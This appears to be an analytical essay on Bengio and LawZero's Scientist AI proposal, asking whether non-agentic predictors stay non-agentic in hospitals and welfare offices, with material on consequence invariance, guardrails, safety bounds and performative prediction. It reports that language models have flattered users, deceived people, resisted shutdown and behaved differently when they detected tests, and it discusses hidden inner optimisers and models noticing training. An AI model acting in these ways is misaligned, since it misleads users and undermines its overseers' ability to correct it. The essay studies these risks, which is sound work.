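# Can AI Systems Built to Explain and Predict Stay Non-Agentic in Medicine and Government?

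## What it means for an AI adviser not to be an agent

A non-agentic AI system answers questions, explains or predicts without pursuing a goal of its own. Writers on AI safety have discussed such systems for well over a decade. The most developed version today is Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the research organisation LawZero, which would estimate what is true and isn't trained to bring about any outcome. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, name medicine and public policy among the fields that advances in AI could help to manage. Both fields already use risk scores, which are much simpler predictors. Two invented examples show that "not an agent" can mean several things.

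A hospital uses a deterioration score on its wards. Every hour, the software takes each patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results and estimates the probability that the patient will need intensive care within a day. The developers fitted the model once to old records and have not changed it since. When the estimate passes 20%, the hospital's software pages a response team, whose doctor examines the patient and quite often leaves without intervening.

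A welfare office uses software that estimates how likely each benefit claim is to be fraudulent and puts "deny" or "grant" at the top of the file. The software doesn't send letters or stop payments, and a caseworker must sign every refusal. But each quarter the vendor tries several versions of the model and keeps the one that leads the office to recover the most money. The caseworkers have a few minutes per file, and most of them sign what the software suggests and would have signed the opposite if it had suggested that for the same file.

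For each score, we can ask whether the model has goals, whether the system around it acts, and whether its advice settles the decision. The hospital's model has no goals and its advice settles little, but the system around it acts, because it pages people without anyone's approval. The fraud system takes no action, but its advice settles who loses a benefit, and the vendor's quarterly contest gives it something close to a goal. Without the contest, the fraud system would have no goals and take no action, but its advice would still settle who loses a benefit. A proposal to build AI without agency does not by itself address that case.

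### Goals, powers and intelligence

*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome in the environment over another, all else being equal. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. An entity is agentic to the extent that it has all three.

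Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, claim that humans risk losing control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals and affordances (means of acting on the world), so removing any one would remove most of that risk. As an extra precaution, they restrict two by proposing a Scientist AI with no goals and very few affordances, while allowing its intelligence to grow.

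Affordances are the hardest pillar to assess for an adviser, because the result depends on whether we count what people do on its advice. The fraud score can only print a word, so its affordances are near zero if we count only what the software can do. But the 2025 paper acknowledges that even an AI confined to an isolated computer has some affordances through the people who operate it. When caseworkers routinely sign off on a "deny", the score's effects can extend as far as the caseworkers' own powers.

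Goal-directedness needs careful treatment because a preference can enter through ordinary statistical choices. The LawZero overview and the 2025 paper both use the example of a classifier. It has no goal if it is fitted by log likelihood, the standard method that rewards a model for giving high probability to what happened, but it does have a preference if its developers give double weight to one class.

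If a patient's true risk of deterioration is p, a model trained with plain log likelihood does best by reporting p. If the developers count every deterioration twice, the model does best by reporting 2p/(1 + p), so a true risk of 20% appears on the screen as 33%. Developers of medical scores have a decent reason to do this, since missing a dying patient is worse than sending a doctor unnecessarily. But the hospital could get exactly the same alerts from an unweighted score by setting the alarm at 20% instead of 33%. The hospital could then see and change the setting that reflects which mistake is worse, and the number on the screen would still be an estimate of the patient's risk. Even the weighted model has only a weak kind of preference, since it favours one answer without pursuing anything.

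*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a stricter test. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, if those actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of an icy strip of three squares and can go left or right. The mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right wins the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left 30%. If the probability that the cheese is on the right fell to 0.1 and the mouse learned of the change, it would go left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

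Thermostats are harder to classify. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, an installed thermostat would carry on as before, so it fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass the test together. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward), where the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not. They add that anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour often has to consider the process that created a system as well as the system itself.

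If the hospital's alerts went to the wrong department by mistake, the deterioration score would keep scoring patients in the same way. Any single version of the fraud model would also stay the same whatever its advice led to. But if appeals became so expensive that each refusal cost the office money, within a quarter or two the vendor's contest would be keeping versions that recommend denial less often. The fraud score and its vendor together adapt to the effects of the score's advice. An auditor couldn't discover this by inspecting the installed software alone, and would need the records of how the vendor chose between versions.

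An obvious objection to the wide reading is that it makes nearly everything people build part of an agent. It would include the hospital's system, because the developers would also have designed something else if paging doctors harmed patients. A workable distinction has to depend on the training process. The Scientist AI papers base one on consequence invariance, the rule that training never rewards or selects a model for the effects of its deployed answers. The fraud vendor breaks that rule, while the hospital's developers follow it. Human purposes still shape the earlier choice of what to predict, since somebody decided that the score should forecast intensive care and not, say, pain.

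A non-agentic model can still make predictions about agents and their goals. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper distinguishes predicting the behaviour of agents from being an agent that predicts in order to influence outcomes. For example, a fraud-scoring model can predict deception without deceiving anyone. A model without goals can still make wrong forecasts, however. The paper's safety argument does not cover mistakes caused by limited data or computing power, or deliberate misuse, and hospitals and welfare offices have reason to worry about both.

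### Oracles and tools

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

In the same year, Holden Karnofsky argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that this picture had left out a safer option. Karnofsky was then helping to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the Singularity Institute was a charity working on the dangers of advanced AI. His model for the safer option was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ask for another. A tool like this calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data, then reports that action with its likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation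 but executes the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in most software, so they can leave the execution out. He took the oracle of the earlier literature to be an agent locked in a box, with motives that its keepers must contain, whereas a tool has no motives and so no reason to trick its user.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that much of the difficulty lies in the reporting step, where it is easy to miss. To explain a complicated plan well, a program would have to model the user, predict how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs, and choose its output for its effect on a person. In a medical example he borrowed from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is near and unavoidable. The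 patient despairs and kills himself, which by the program's criterion eliminates the disease at no cost. Asking the program for its reasons may not help either. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a search tree of billions of positions, which the user would have to take on trust.

Karnofsky's argument is stronger for scores like those in the two examples, because software that prints a fitted probability does not search through explanations for the one with the best effect. Yudkowsky's objection applies when a developer tunes the presentation, for instance by keeping whichever wording gets the most clinicians to comply. It also applies to advice written by language models, since, as Bengio and colleagues point out, training on human feedback rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them.

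Karnofsky's tool also differs from LawZero's Scientist AI proposal because it computes the best action by some measure. Somebody's goal is therefore already in the calculation, and only the execution is missing. The Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that takes a question and returns a probability, does not rank actions.

Yudkowsky also admitted that he had tried to work out what people gain, and how much, when a human approves a machine's suggestion, but had not got far in stating it precisely. This admission matters more for a hospital ward or a benefits office than anything about superhuman planners.

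### From information to action

Karnofsky's two endings, report and execute, omit the arrangements between them. Four of these are worth distinguishing, most usefully by what happens if nobody acts.

| Step | Deterioration score | Fraud score | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows a risk of 24% | The file shows a probability of fraud | Nothing happens |
| Recommendation | The screen advises calling the team | The file says "deny" | Nothing happens |
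| Default | The page goes out in five minutes unless a nurse cancels it | The refusal takes effect on Friday unless a caseworker objects | The proposal takes effect |
| Automatic action | The page goes out at once | The payment stops at once | The proposal has already taken effect |

The first two rows describe advisory tools, which take no further step themselves. With a default, the model's output takes effect unless a person objects. The model can be identical in all four rows because the difference lies in the scaffold, the ordinary code that calls the model, connects it to other tools and determines what gets released or done. So a developer can truthfully describe a model as non-agentic while a customer uses it as the bottom row describes.

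Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could turn their system, Scientist AI, into an agent, even inadvertently, with a program that repeatedly asks what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carries out the answers. The guarantees in the 2026 Scientist AI paper do not cover the safety of such programs, known as agentic scaffolds. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that traces the idea of tool AI to Karnofsky's discussions in 2011, argues on economic grounds that customers will want them. Yudkowsky had already noted that much software acts without first advising a person. For example, a car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval.

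Automatic action is not always worrying. Scientist AI's guardrail belongs in the bottom row because it withholds an answer without asking anyone when the estimated harm passes a set threshold, but people can audit that criterion. The steps show who must act before something happens, not how much is at stake. An automatic page takes ten minutes of a doctor's time, while a recommendation to refuse a benefit can leave someone unable to pay the rent if the caseworker follows it.

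### Measuring what the advice changes

Whether the caseworker follows the tool's output depends on human behavior, and the usual evidence is the override rate, the share of cases in which the person decides against that output. An office can calculate this rate from its own logs. Neither a low rate nor a high one reliably shows whether caseworkers are rubber-stamping the output or judging cases independently.

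What one wants to know is the advice effect, meaning how much the final decision changes when the advice is changed and the case is kept the same. For refusals it is a simple difference:

advice effect = share refused when the advice says "deny" − share refused when the advice says "grant", for identical files.

Suppose caseworkers refuse identical files in 80% of cases when the advice is "deny" and in 10% when it is "grant". The advice effect is 70 percentage points. If half the files receive each kind of advice, the override rate is 15% (20% of one half and 10% of the other). An office could present that rate as a sign of healthy scrutiny.

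A high rate of agreement does not by itself show that caseworkers defer to the tool. Suppose caseworkers in a different office agree with it in 95% of cases, but reviewers who never saw the advice would have reached the tool's answer in 93% of the same cases. On balance, the advice has raised agreement by only two percentage points. Most of the agreement comes from easy files that any competent person would decide the same way. Even this comparison does not show that the caseworkers are independent. Because they and the tool mostly favored the same answer, it provides little evidence of what they would do with a plain case on which the tool was wrong. Testing that would require changing the advice.

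A high override rate can also mislead. Suppose caseworkers refuse half of the claims that software marks "deny" and none that it marks "grant", regardless of what is in the file. The advice effect is 50 points, and only claimants marked "deny" ever lose a benefit. If the software marks one claim in ten "deny", the office can report an override rate of 50% if it counts only those claims, or 5% if it counts them all.

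The advice effect is harder to measure. Researchers have to give the same files to comparable reviewers and vary the advice at random, ideally with another group that sees no advice. Doing this on live cases would mean giving deliberately wrong advice about someone's treatment or income, so researchers would naturally use old or made-up files. Reviewers may well read those more carefully than they read real files after an afternoon of reviewing. The average effect can also be misleading, because advice may change no decisions in clear cases and nearly all of them in borderline ones.

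A large advice effect is not a fault in itself. A hospital buys a deterioration score so that doctors will sometimes act differently, and if the score is accurate, patients are better off when they do. No particular figure marks the point at which advice becomes a de facto decision, one that a person formally takes but that the tool's output settles in practice. At 100 points, the person contributes only a signature. At 70, it would be hard to tell a refused claimant that the caseworker had made the decision, whether the "deny" came from a model fitted once to old records, with no stake in the result, or from one that a vendor had selected for the money it brought in.

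## Training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

The fraud vendor kept whichever version of its model recovered the most money, so anyone who read the vendor's records could find the goal. Bengio and colleagues worry about what they call implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that a system's designers never specified and may be unable to detect from its answers.

Bengio and colleagues trace this problem to the two stages of training today's large language models. A model first learns to continue text written by people, who have purposes of their own. To continue an email from an employee who is fighting dismissal, it has to produce pleading, bluffing and self-defence. They think it plausible that a model takes on some of the drives behind the text it imitates, including self-preservation. Developers then reward answers that human raters approve of, but raters can approve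 of false answers. Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that his chest pain is surely a pulled muscle. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, training can unintentionally produce a model that reassures him even if he has heart disease.

Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the Scientist AI paper, places flattery at one end of a range that runs to deception and resistance to shutdown. Flattery is milder than either, but a chatbot that validates dangerous beliefs or plans can still harm vulnerable users.

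Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which existing models deceived people, resisted shutdown or behaved differently when they detected a test. There is less evidence about what causes this behaviour. A model might resist shutdown because it has absorbed a human drive, or because its training rewarded finishing the task. Scientist AI is meant to remove both sources, so the case for it doesn't depend on knowing which one matters more.

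A clinic or benefits office may use a chatbot built on one of these general-purpose models. Even if the vendor adds instructions or further training on medical or legal text, the model has already learned to imitate people and to give answers they approve of. The safety argument for Scientist AI does not cover such a chatbot, because Bengio and colleagues require a Predictor that does not start from a pretrained language model, learns only from specially prepared records and is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. LawZero plans to try fine-tuning an existing model towards the same objective, but Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast in April 2026, notes in his summary that this loses the mathematical guarantees.

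The hospital's deterioration score doesn't need this argument either, because it was never trained to imitate people's writing or win a rater's approval, and so has little opportunity to acquire a hidden goal. The Scientist AI design is meant to produce a system that can answer almost any question in plain language and still have as little stake in the result as that score.

### Separating claims from facts

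Scientist AI can learn from much the same text as a chatbot, but software first sorts the text into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, a program's output or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with where and when. Most ordinary text is classed as a communication act by default.

In a hospital's files, a potassium level from the laboratory analyser could count as a factual observation. But a discharge letter diagnosing pneumonia would be recorded as something like "Dr Lee wrote on 3 March that the patient had pneumonia", which remains true even if Dr Lee was wrong.

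With labels alone, a model could learn who tends to say what without estimating whether it is true. So whenever a source claims X, the training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the claim, and the model must give it a probability. If the patient did have pneumonia, that fact would help explain the letter, the antibiotic order and the shadow on the X-ray. Bengio and colleagues expect such facts to dominate the model's explanations because each one accounts for many records.

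Hospitals and welfare offices would depend heavily on that expectation because much of their data consists of people's accounts. A caseworker's note that a claimant "seems evasive" might reflect the claimant's behaviour, the caseworker's habits or a bad interpreter. Bengio and colleagues treat the expectation as an assumption to test by experiment. They specify what the sorting must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm, and they accept that the sorting will sometimes go wrong. For instance, a blood result from a mislabelled tube could enter the data as a fact about the wrong patient. Bengio and colleagues also do not guarantee that the system would reach the truth on moral questions, such as whether a claimant deserves help.

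### From fixed data to a probability

The target of training is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the belief that results from weighing a fixed body of evidence against a starting belief. In symbols,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is the starting belief, or prior, D_n is the dataset of n records, x is the context of a question and y is the statement in question. The Predictor's answer, Q(y | x), is an approximation to P_n(y | x).

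Suppose 5% of a certain group of benefit claimants have undeclared earnings. Neighbours write to the office to accuse 40% of the claimants who do have such earnings and 2% of those who don't. For a claimant whom a neighbour has accused, the posterior probability of undeclared earnings is

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 51%.

A model that imitates the office's correspondence might learn that a refusal usually follows an accusation, and write a refusal. The Predictor should report 51% without recommending what to do about it.

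Training reduces an error measure, J(Q), that equals zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every question. J contains no term for whether an answer pleased anyone. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting answers honest because they depend on the prior, the data and the type of model, not on their consequences. An honest answer can still be wrong. For example, if spiteful letters are really three times as common as the records suggest, the correct figure for the accused claimant is 26%, not 51%.

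No computer can calculate this posterior exactly for questions in ordinary language, but Bengio and colleagues argue that unjustified confidence becomes rare as computing power grows. The user chooses the margin that defines unjustified confidence. At a margin of 10%, the Predictor's confidence is unjustified if it reports more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Their proof assumes that the Predictor comes close to the posterior on nearly all the questions it is asked in use, but questions about a patient with a very unusual disease may be among the exceptions.

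For harder questions, the Predictor works with an Explainer, a second trained model that generates intermediate statements. If the question is whether a confused patient will deteriorate overnight, the Explainer might generate "the patient has an infection". If the Predictor gives the infection a probability of 30%, and puts the risk of deterioration at 50% with an infection and 10% without, the overall risk is 22% (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1). In practice the system would sample several sets of statements and average the results, and it could show the statements to the user as an explanation. The Explainer is also used during training, where its statements help train the Predictor to estimate the probability of facts that no record states directly.

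The Predictor is stateless, meaning it keeps no memory from one question to the next. This makes it harder for a trained network to carry out a scheme that needs many steps, because it cannot save information for later. The product as a whole may still have a memory, since the surrounding software can keep a history and include it in the next question, as a hospital would probably want.

### Withholding risky answers

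The Predictor always returns a number, and the scaffold decides whether anyone sees it. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely some harmful event H would be if the answer went out, and how likely if the system stayed silent. It compares the two as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if

log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α,

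where α is a threshold that people set in advance. This is the guardrail.

Because the guardrail measures added risk in log-odds, it can block one answer and release another that raises the risk of harm by the same number of percentage points. With α at 0.5, it blocks an answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2%, a log-odds difference of 0.70, but releases one that raises it from 40% to 41%, a difference of only 0.04. On a ward full of very sick patients, the guardrail would therefore let through additions to risk that it would stop in a healthy population, unless the hospital chose α with this in mind.

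A more basic difficulty in hospitals is that Bengio and colleagues assume silence is the cautious option. They say that settings where silence carries its own risk need separate analysis, and a ward at night is one of them. The formula measures only what an answer adds to the harm expected from silence, so an answer would pass even if it left the patient in as much danger as no answer.

The designers must also name the harm, and the Predictor estimates the risk. If training left the Predictor with a poor grasp of how a drug interacts with kidney disease, its advice about the drug and its estimate of the danger could both be wrong. *AI Safety* (2026) places Scientist AI within a wider set of controls and proposes complementing it with checks that are at least partly independent of the Predictor.

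### Consequence invariance

Training must not take consequences into account, although the guardrail does so by design. The fraud vendor broke this rule. Bengio and colleagues apply it to the training objective, the procedure for updating the model, and the choice of which saved version to keep. None of these may contain a signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers.

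The rule forbids some practices that sound harmless, such as a hospital running three versions of a model on its wards and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out most accurate. Staff respond to the forecasts, so a version could be the most accurate partly because its forecasts changed what happened to the patients. Bengio and colleagues do allow developers to add later observations to the dataset for a new training run, though retraining on the results of earlier advice brings its own problems.

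They also give a mathematical definition. Consider every reversible rearrangement σ of the possible futures that leaves the past alone and keeps the prior probability of every event the same. Let σQ be the Predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the rearranged question. Then, for every such σ:

- a Predictor is consequence-invariant if σQ = Q;
- a training objective is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q);
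- a training process is consequence-invariant if it moves from σQ to σQ′ with the same probability as from Q to Q′.

A training process with no stake in the future should be unaffected by swapping two futures that are indistinguishable under the prior. Bengio and colleagues impose this invariance condition on the objective and the training process, but not on every Predictor produced during training, because a half-trained model will make asymmetric errors. They prove that the posterior satisfies the condition. A useless Predictor that answers 50% to every question also satisfies it, so invariance alone does not show that a Predictor is good.

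Their example is a number that moves one step left or right at a time, where publishing a forecast of "right" makes a move to the right more likely. The prior is symmetric between left and right, so swapping them is a permitted rearrangement. This means a consequence-invariant Predictor that pushes the number to the right at −5 must push it equally hard to the left at +5. It can't steer the number to +10 from both positions, since that would require pushing right at both. But it could steer the number towards zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero unchanged.

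The protection depends on how many rearrangements exist and whether they affect the outcome in question. Bengio and colleagues largely don't analyse whether the rearrangements affect the outcome, or exactly how the mathematical definition relates to the plain rule. They also say the mathematical property is hard to certify by testing a finished system from outside, so a hospital or ministry that wanted assurance would have to look at how the developer trained the model and chose between versions.

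### The safety bound

Even without a reward for consequences, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The central theorem limits the probability of this.

Designers choose a harmful event H and a limit, A_safe, on how much the system may raise the log-odds of H. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise those log-odds by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The definition uses probabilities from the posterior P_n, so it covers only harm that is foreseeable from the training data.

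Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible Predictors into bands with roughly equal error J. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C_bad is the largest factor by which training may multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. The theorem is

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Whichever band the trained Predictor falls in, the chance that it is dangerous was at most R_shell at the start of training, and training can raise that chance by at most a factor of C_bad. The chance is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in each band, and averaging over the bands gives the same limit.

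As an illustration, if R_shell were 10⁻⁹ and C_bad were 10³, the bound would be 10⁻⁶, or one dangerous Predictor in a million training runs. With the same R_shell, a C_bad of 10⁹ would give a bound of 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite, so it doesn't guarantee a useful bound. If any dangerous Predictors exist, C_bad must be at least 1, because it has to hold at the first step, before training has changed anything. The bound can therefore never be smaller than R_shell.

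The safety argument depends on dangerous Predictors being extremely rare. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are when the harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm would require it to misjudge 100 critical turns in conversations with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

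Bengio and colleagues say the figure gives a sense of scale and the theorem does not assume independence. This caution matters because software errors are often far from independent. Suppose one Predictor in a hundred misreads a common slang term for self-harm, and this single flaw causes all 10,000 errors. The dangerous fraction is then 10⁻², and a C_bad of 10³ gives a bound of 10. They accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous. They expect it to be rare because it would conflict with what else the model has learned, but they have not measured how rare.

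Many of the harms that concern hospitals and welfare offices can occur without coordination between a Predictor's answers. If H is the event that at least one patient dies after a wrong reassurance, many mediocre Predictors would count as dangerous. R_shell might then be close to 1, which would make the bound uninformative. The theorem is about an adviser that pursues a harmful plan across many answers, and is of little help in deciding whether a forecast is good enough to use on patients.

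Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R_shell or C_bad in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors among models with similar error. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. A simpler result avoids both quantities. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior. But that result requires the posterior, behind its guardrail, to stay within the limit over a whole period of use. This matters because small increases in risk could add up. If 100 answers each added 0.04 to the log-odds of harm, and these additions simply accumulated, a risk of 1% would become about 36%.

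The safety argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agentic systems built on top of the Predictor, adversarial questions, interactions between several Predictors, or data chosen to steer the posterior. The fraud score could do harm in any of these ways without having a goal. For example, a vendor might train an honest Predictor on too few cases from one group of claimants, or an office might use accurate forecasts to drive away people who are entitled to help.

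### Objections to the design

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post on an online forum, argues that a system cannot learn causes by reading alone. A correlation may reflect a cause, a reversed cause, a common cause or how someone selected the data, and more data of the same kind won't show which. For example, patients whom doctors visit often may have a higher death rate because doctors visit the sickest patients most. Telling these possibilities apart requires assumptions or experiments, and the post presents reinforcement learning as the way for an AI to experiment.

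A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes in words. The post's author answered that such a system would only index existing human knowledge. Bengio and colleagues separate the experiment from the learner, leaving action to people or to audited scaffold code. In their 2025 paper, they add that a system can use probabilistic predictions to design experiments without reinforcement learning. Medicine already works in much this way, since a statistician can learn from a randomised trial without treating any patients. The objection shows that a Predictor will often have to remain uncertain until somebody runs the trial, but not that the Predictor itself must act.

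The same post discusses users who request a plan. The answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to do the research. A welfare minister who asked how to cut fraud losses could likewise learn that the most effective step is to automate refusals. The guardrail might block such an answer, but only if the designers had named the resulting harm and the Predictor foresaw it. If the ministry carries out the plan, it will have acquired an agent, even though the Predictor remains non-agentic. The safety argument does not cover that agent, so the critics are right about this limit of the proposal.

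Training for accurate prediction might also produce an inner optimiser, a part of the model that pursues a goal of its own while giving accurate answers most of the time. Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimiser would have to make coordinated errors to cause serious harm, that such patterns are rare at every level of error, and that training contains no signal that favours them. The lack of such a signal is an advantage over training by reward. The rest of the reply repeats the safety bound, so it depends on the same two quantities, which nobody can compute.

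Questioning the system may not reveal an inner optimiser, because a model could hold information internally that never appears in its answers. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer partly addresses it. The Explainer must put its reasons into words, the Predictor must give each one a probability, and training penalises reasons that don't fit together or don't support the conclusion. An invented justification should therefore make the model less accurate. Bengio and colleagues concede that some internal representations may have no verbal form, in which case this check would miss them. They maintain that the bound holds even if the problem remains unsolved, which again makes the argument depend on C_bad and R_shell.

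Other critics accept that the design may be safe but doubt that it can compete. The forum post argues that a system forbidden to explore will always trail systems that are allowed to. A commenter on Wiblin's interview imagines two armies, one with a machine that advises soldiers where to aim and another with a machine that fires the weapons itself. The second army would be faster even if both machines' knowledge were equally good. The commenter expects the same result in business if a company that receives excellent AI advice competes with one staffed entirely by AI systems.

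Bengio says in the interview that Scientist AI can use the same kinds of network and much of the same data as current models, and may generalise better because it learns causes. He wants to use the Predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents, and later to build an agent from it with similar guarantees. The 2026 paper does not test whether the Predictor would match current models.

Competition would probably affect a hospital ward less than a battlefield. Doctors and nurses will carry out the treatment in any case, and an accurate forecast is useful to them even if the software does nothing else. A benefits office with a long backlog may want a system that also writes the letters and stops the payments, because that would save more staff time.

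### What exists by late 2026

The case for Scientist AI is still mainly theoretical. LawZero's research page features one experimental paper, and it provides no evidence about whether the Scientist AI method works. The paper tests existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while they processed a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence was affected. All the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembles a common training technique, so a model might be able to notice when it is in training.

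LawZero plans to train small models from scratch with the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. It also plans to fine-tune existing open models. This would be quicker and could show whether honesty improves without a collapse in ability, but it would not provide the guarantees.

LawZero's resources are modest for a project that hopes to influence the most capable systems. According to Wiblin's summary, it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026 and would need billions to build a frontier model. In 2026, LawZero reported a team of about 25 researchers and hoped to reach about 70 by the end of the year. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale.

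Researchers could test some of the assumptions well before anyone builds a frontier model. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving a system pairs of questions that differ only in form, such as whether a drug is safe and whether a given source would claim it is. A Predictor that had only learned to imitate its sources would tend to give the same answer to both.

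## Predictions that change what they predict

A Predictor with no stake in the outcome still affects it whenever people act on its answers. If the deterioration score is 40% and a doctor starts antibiotics, the patient may never need intensive care. The hospital's records then make the 40% look like an error, although it may have been a good estimate of the risk without antibiotics. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a public-health example in which an epidemic forecast prompts drastic action against the disease and afterwards seems wrong.

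A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's terms, a prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

### When the data depend on the model

Developers usually fit a model to data from one population and assume that the population will stay the same once the model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption. They write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the cases and outcomes that result when people act on that model. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it helps to produce:

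PR(θ) = E_{Z ~ D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ),

where Z is a case with its outcome, ℓ is the model's error on that case and E takes the average. Because θ appears in both the error and the data, a developer can lower the risk in two ways, by improving the forecasts or by making people easier to forecast.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from using it. It is performatively optimal if no model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that these can be different models, and the same calculation applies to an employment office. Suppose half of the jobseekers have worked recently. Without any forecasts, 60% of them find a job within six months, compared with 40% of the rest. Caseworkers put more effort into people with good forecasts, so a published forecast above 50% raises a person's chance of finding a job, and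 one below 50% lowers it, by a quarter of the difference between the forecast and 50%.

A model fitted to the old records forecasts a 60% chance for recent workers, and publishing that forecast raises their real chance to 62.5%. Retraining on the new records raises the forecast to 62.5%, and publishing it raises the real chance to 63.1%. After a few more rounds, both settle at 63.3%. For people without recent work, they settle at 36.7%. The model is now stable, and its forecasts are correct.

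A model that reported 70% and 30% would move the real chances to 65% and 35%. Every forecast would be off by five points, but the average squared error would fall from 0.2322 to 0.2300 because outcomes are easier to predict when their chances are further from 50%. Part of that gain comes from making it harder for people without recent work to find a job. In general, if μ is the original distance from 50% (here 0.1) and ε is the strength of the reaction (here 0.25), the stable model reports a distance of μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model reports a distance of μ/(1 − 2ε).

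Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. They also show that stable and optimal models are close together under similar conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for stable models converge to the model with the highest performative risk. A vendor's assurance that its model no longer changes when retrained is therefore weak evidence of quality.

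### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

In the 2026 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues state a consistency condition for publishing a forecast:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

As before, Q(y | x) is the Predictor's probability for a statement y, such as "this patient will be alive in a year", given the system's information about the patient, x. The other two symbols are new:
- Q̃(y | x) is the number the scaffold publishes.
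- do(Q̃(y | x) = q) means that the scaffold sets the published number to q, and the Predictor accounts for the effects of this.

The "do" matters because a published forecast can also be evidence of how sick the patient already was. In old records, patients with low forecasts may have died more often simply because they were sicker. Setting the number to 20% for this patient doesn't change how sick she already was, so it should change only the Predictor's estimates of what happens next.

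A number that satisfies the condition is a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of survival with treatment and 20% without, and her doctors treat only if the survival forecast is at least 50%, perhaps because the treatment is unpleasant and they want to spare dying patients from it. The middle column of the table shows the results of this rule. The last column shows the results of the opposite rule, where doctors treat only patients whose forecast is below 50%.

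| Published forecast | Survival if doctors treat at 50% or more | Survival if doctors treat below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 49% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% |

In the middle column, a published forecast of either 20% or 80% turns out to be correct. In the last column, no published forecast can be correct, because every forecast below 50% leads to 80% survival and every other forecast leads to 20%. If a hospital kept retraining its model on the results, the forecasts would swing between 20% and 80%. Yet warning scores are usually meant to work as in the last column, since hospitals want a bad forecast to trigger a rescue.

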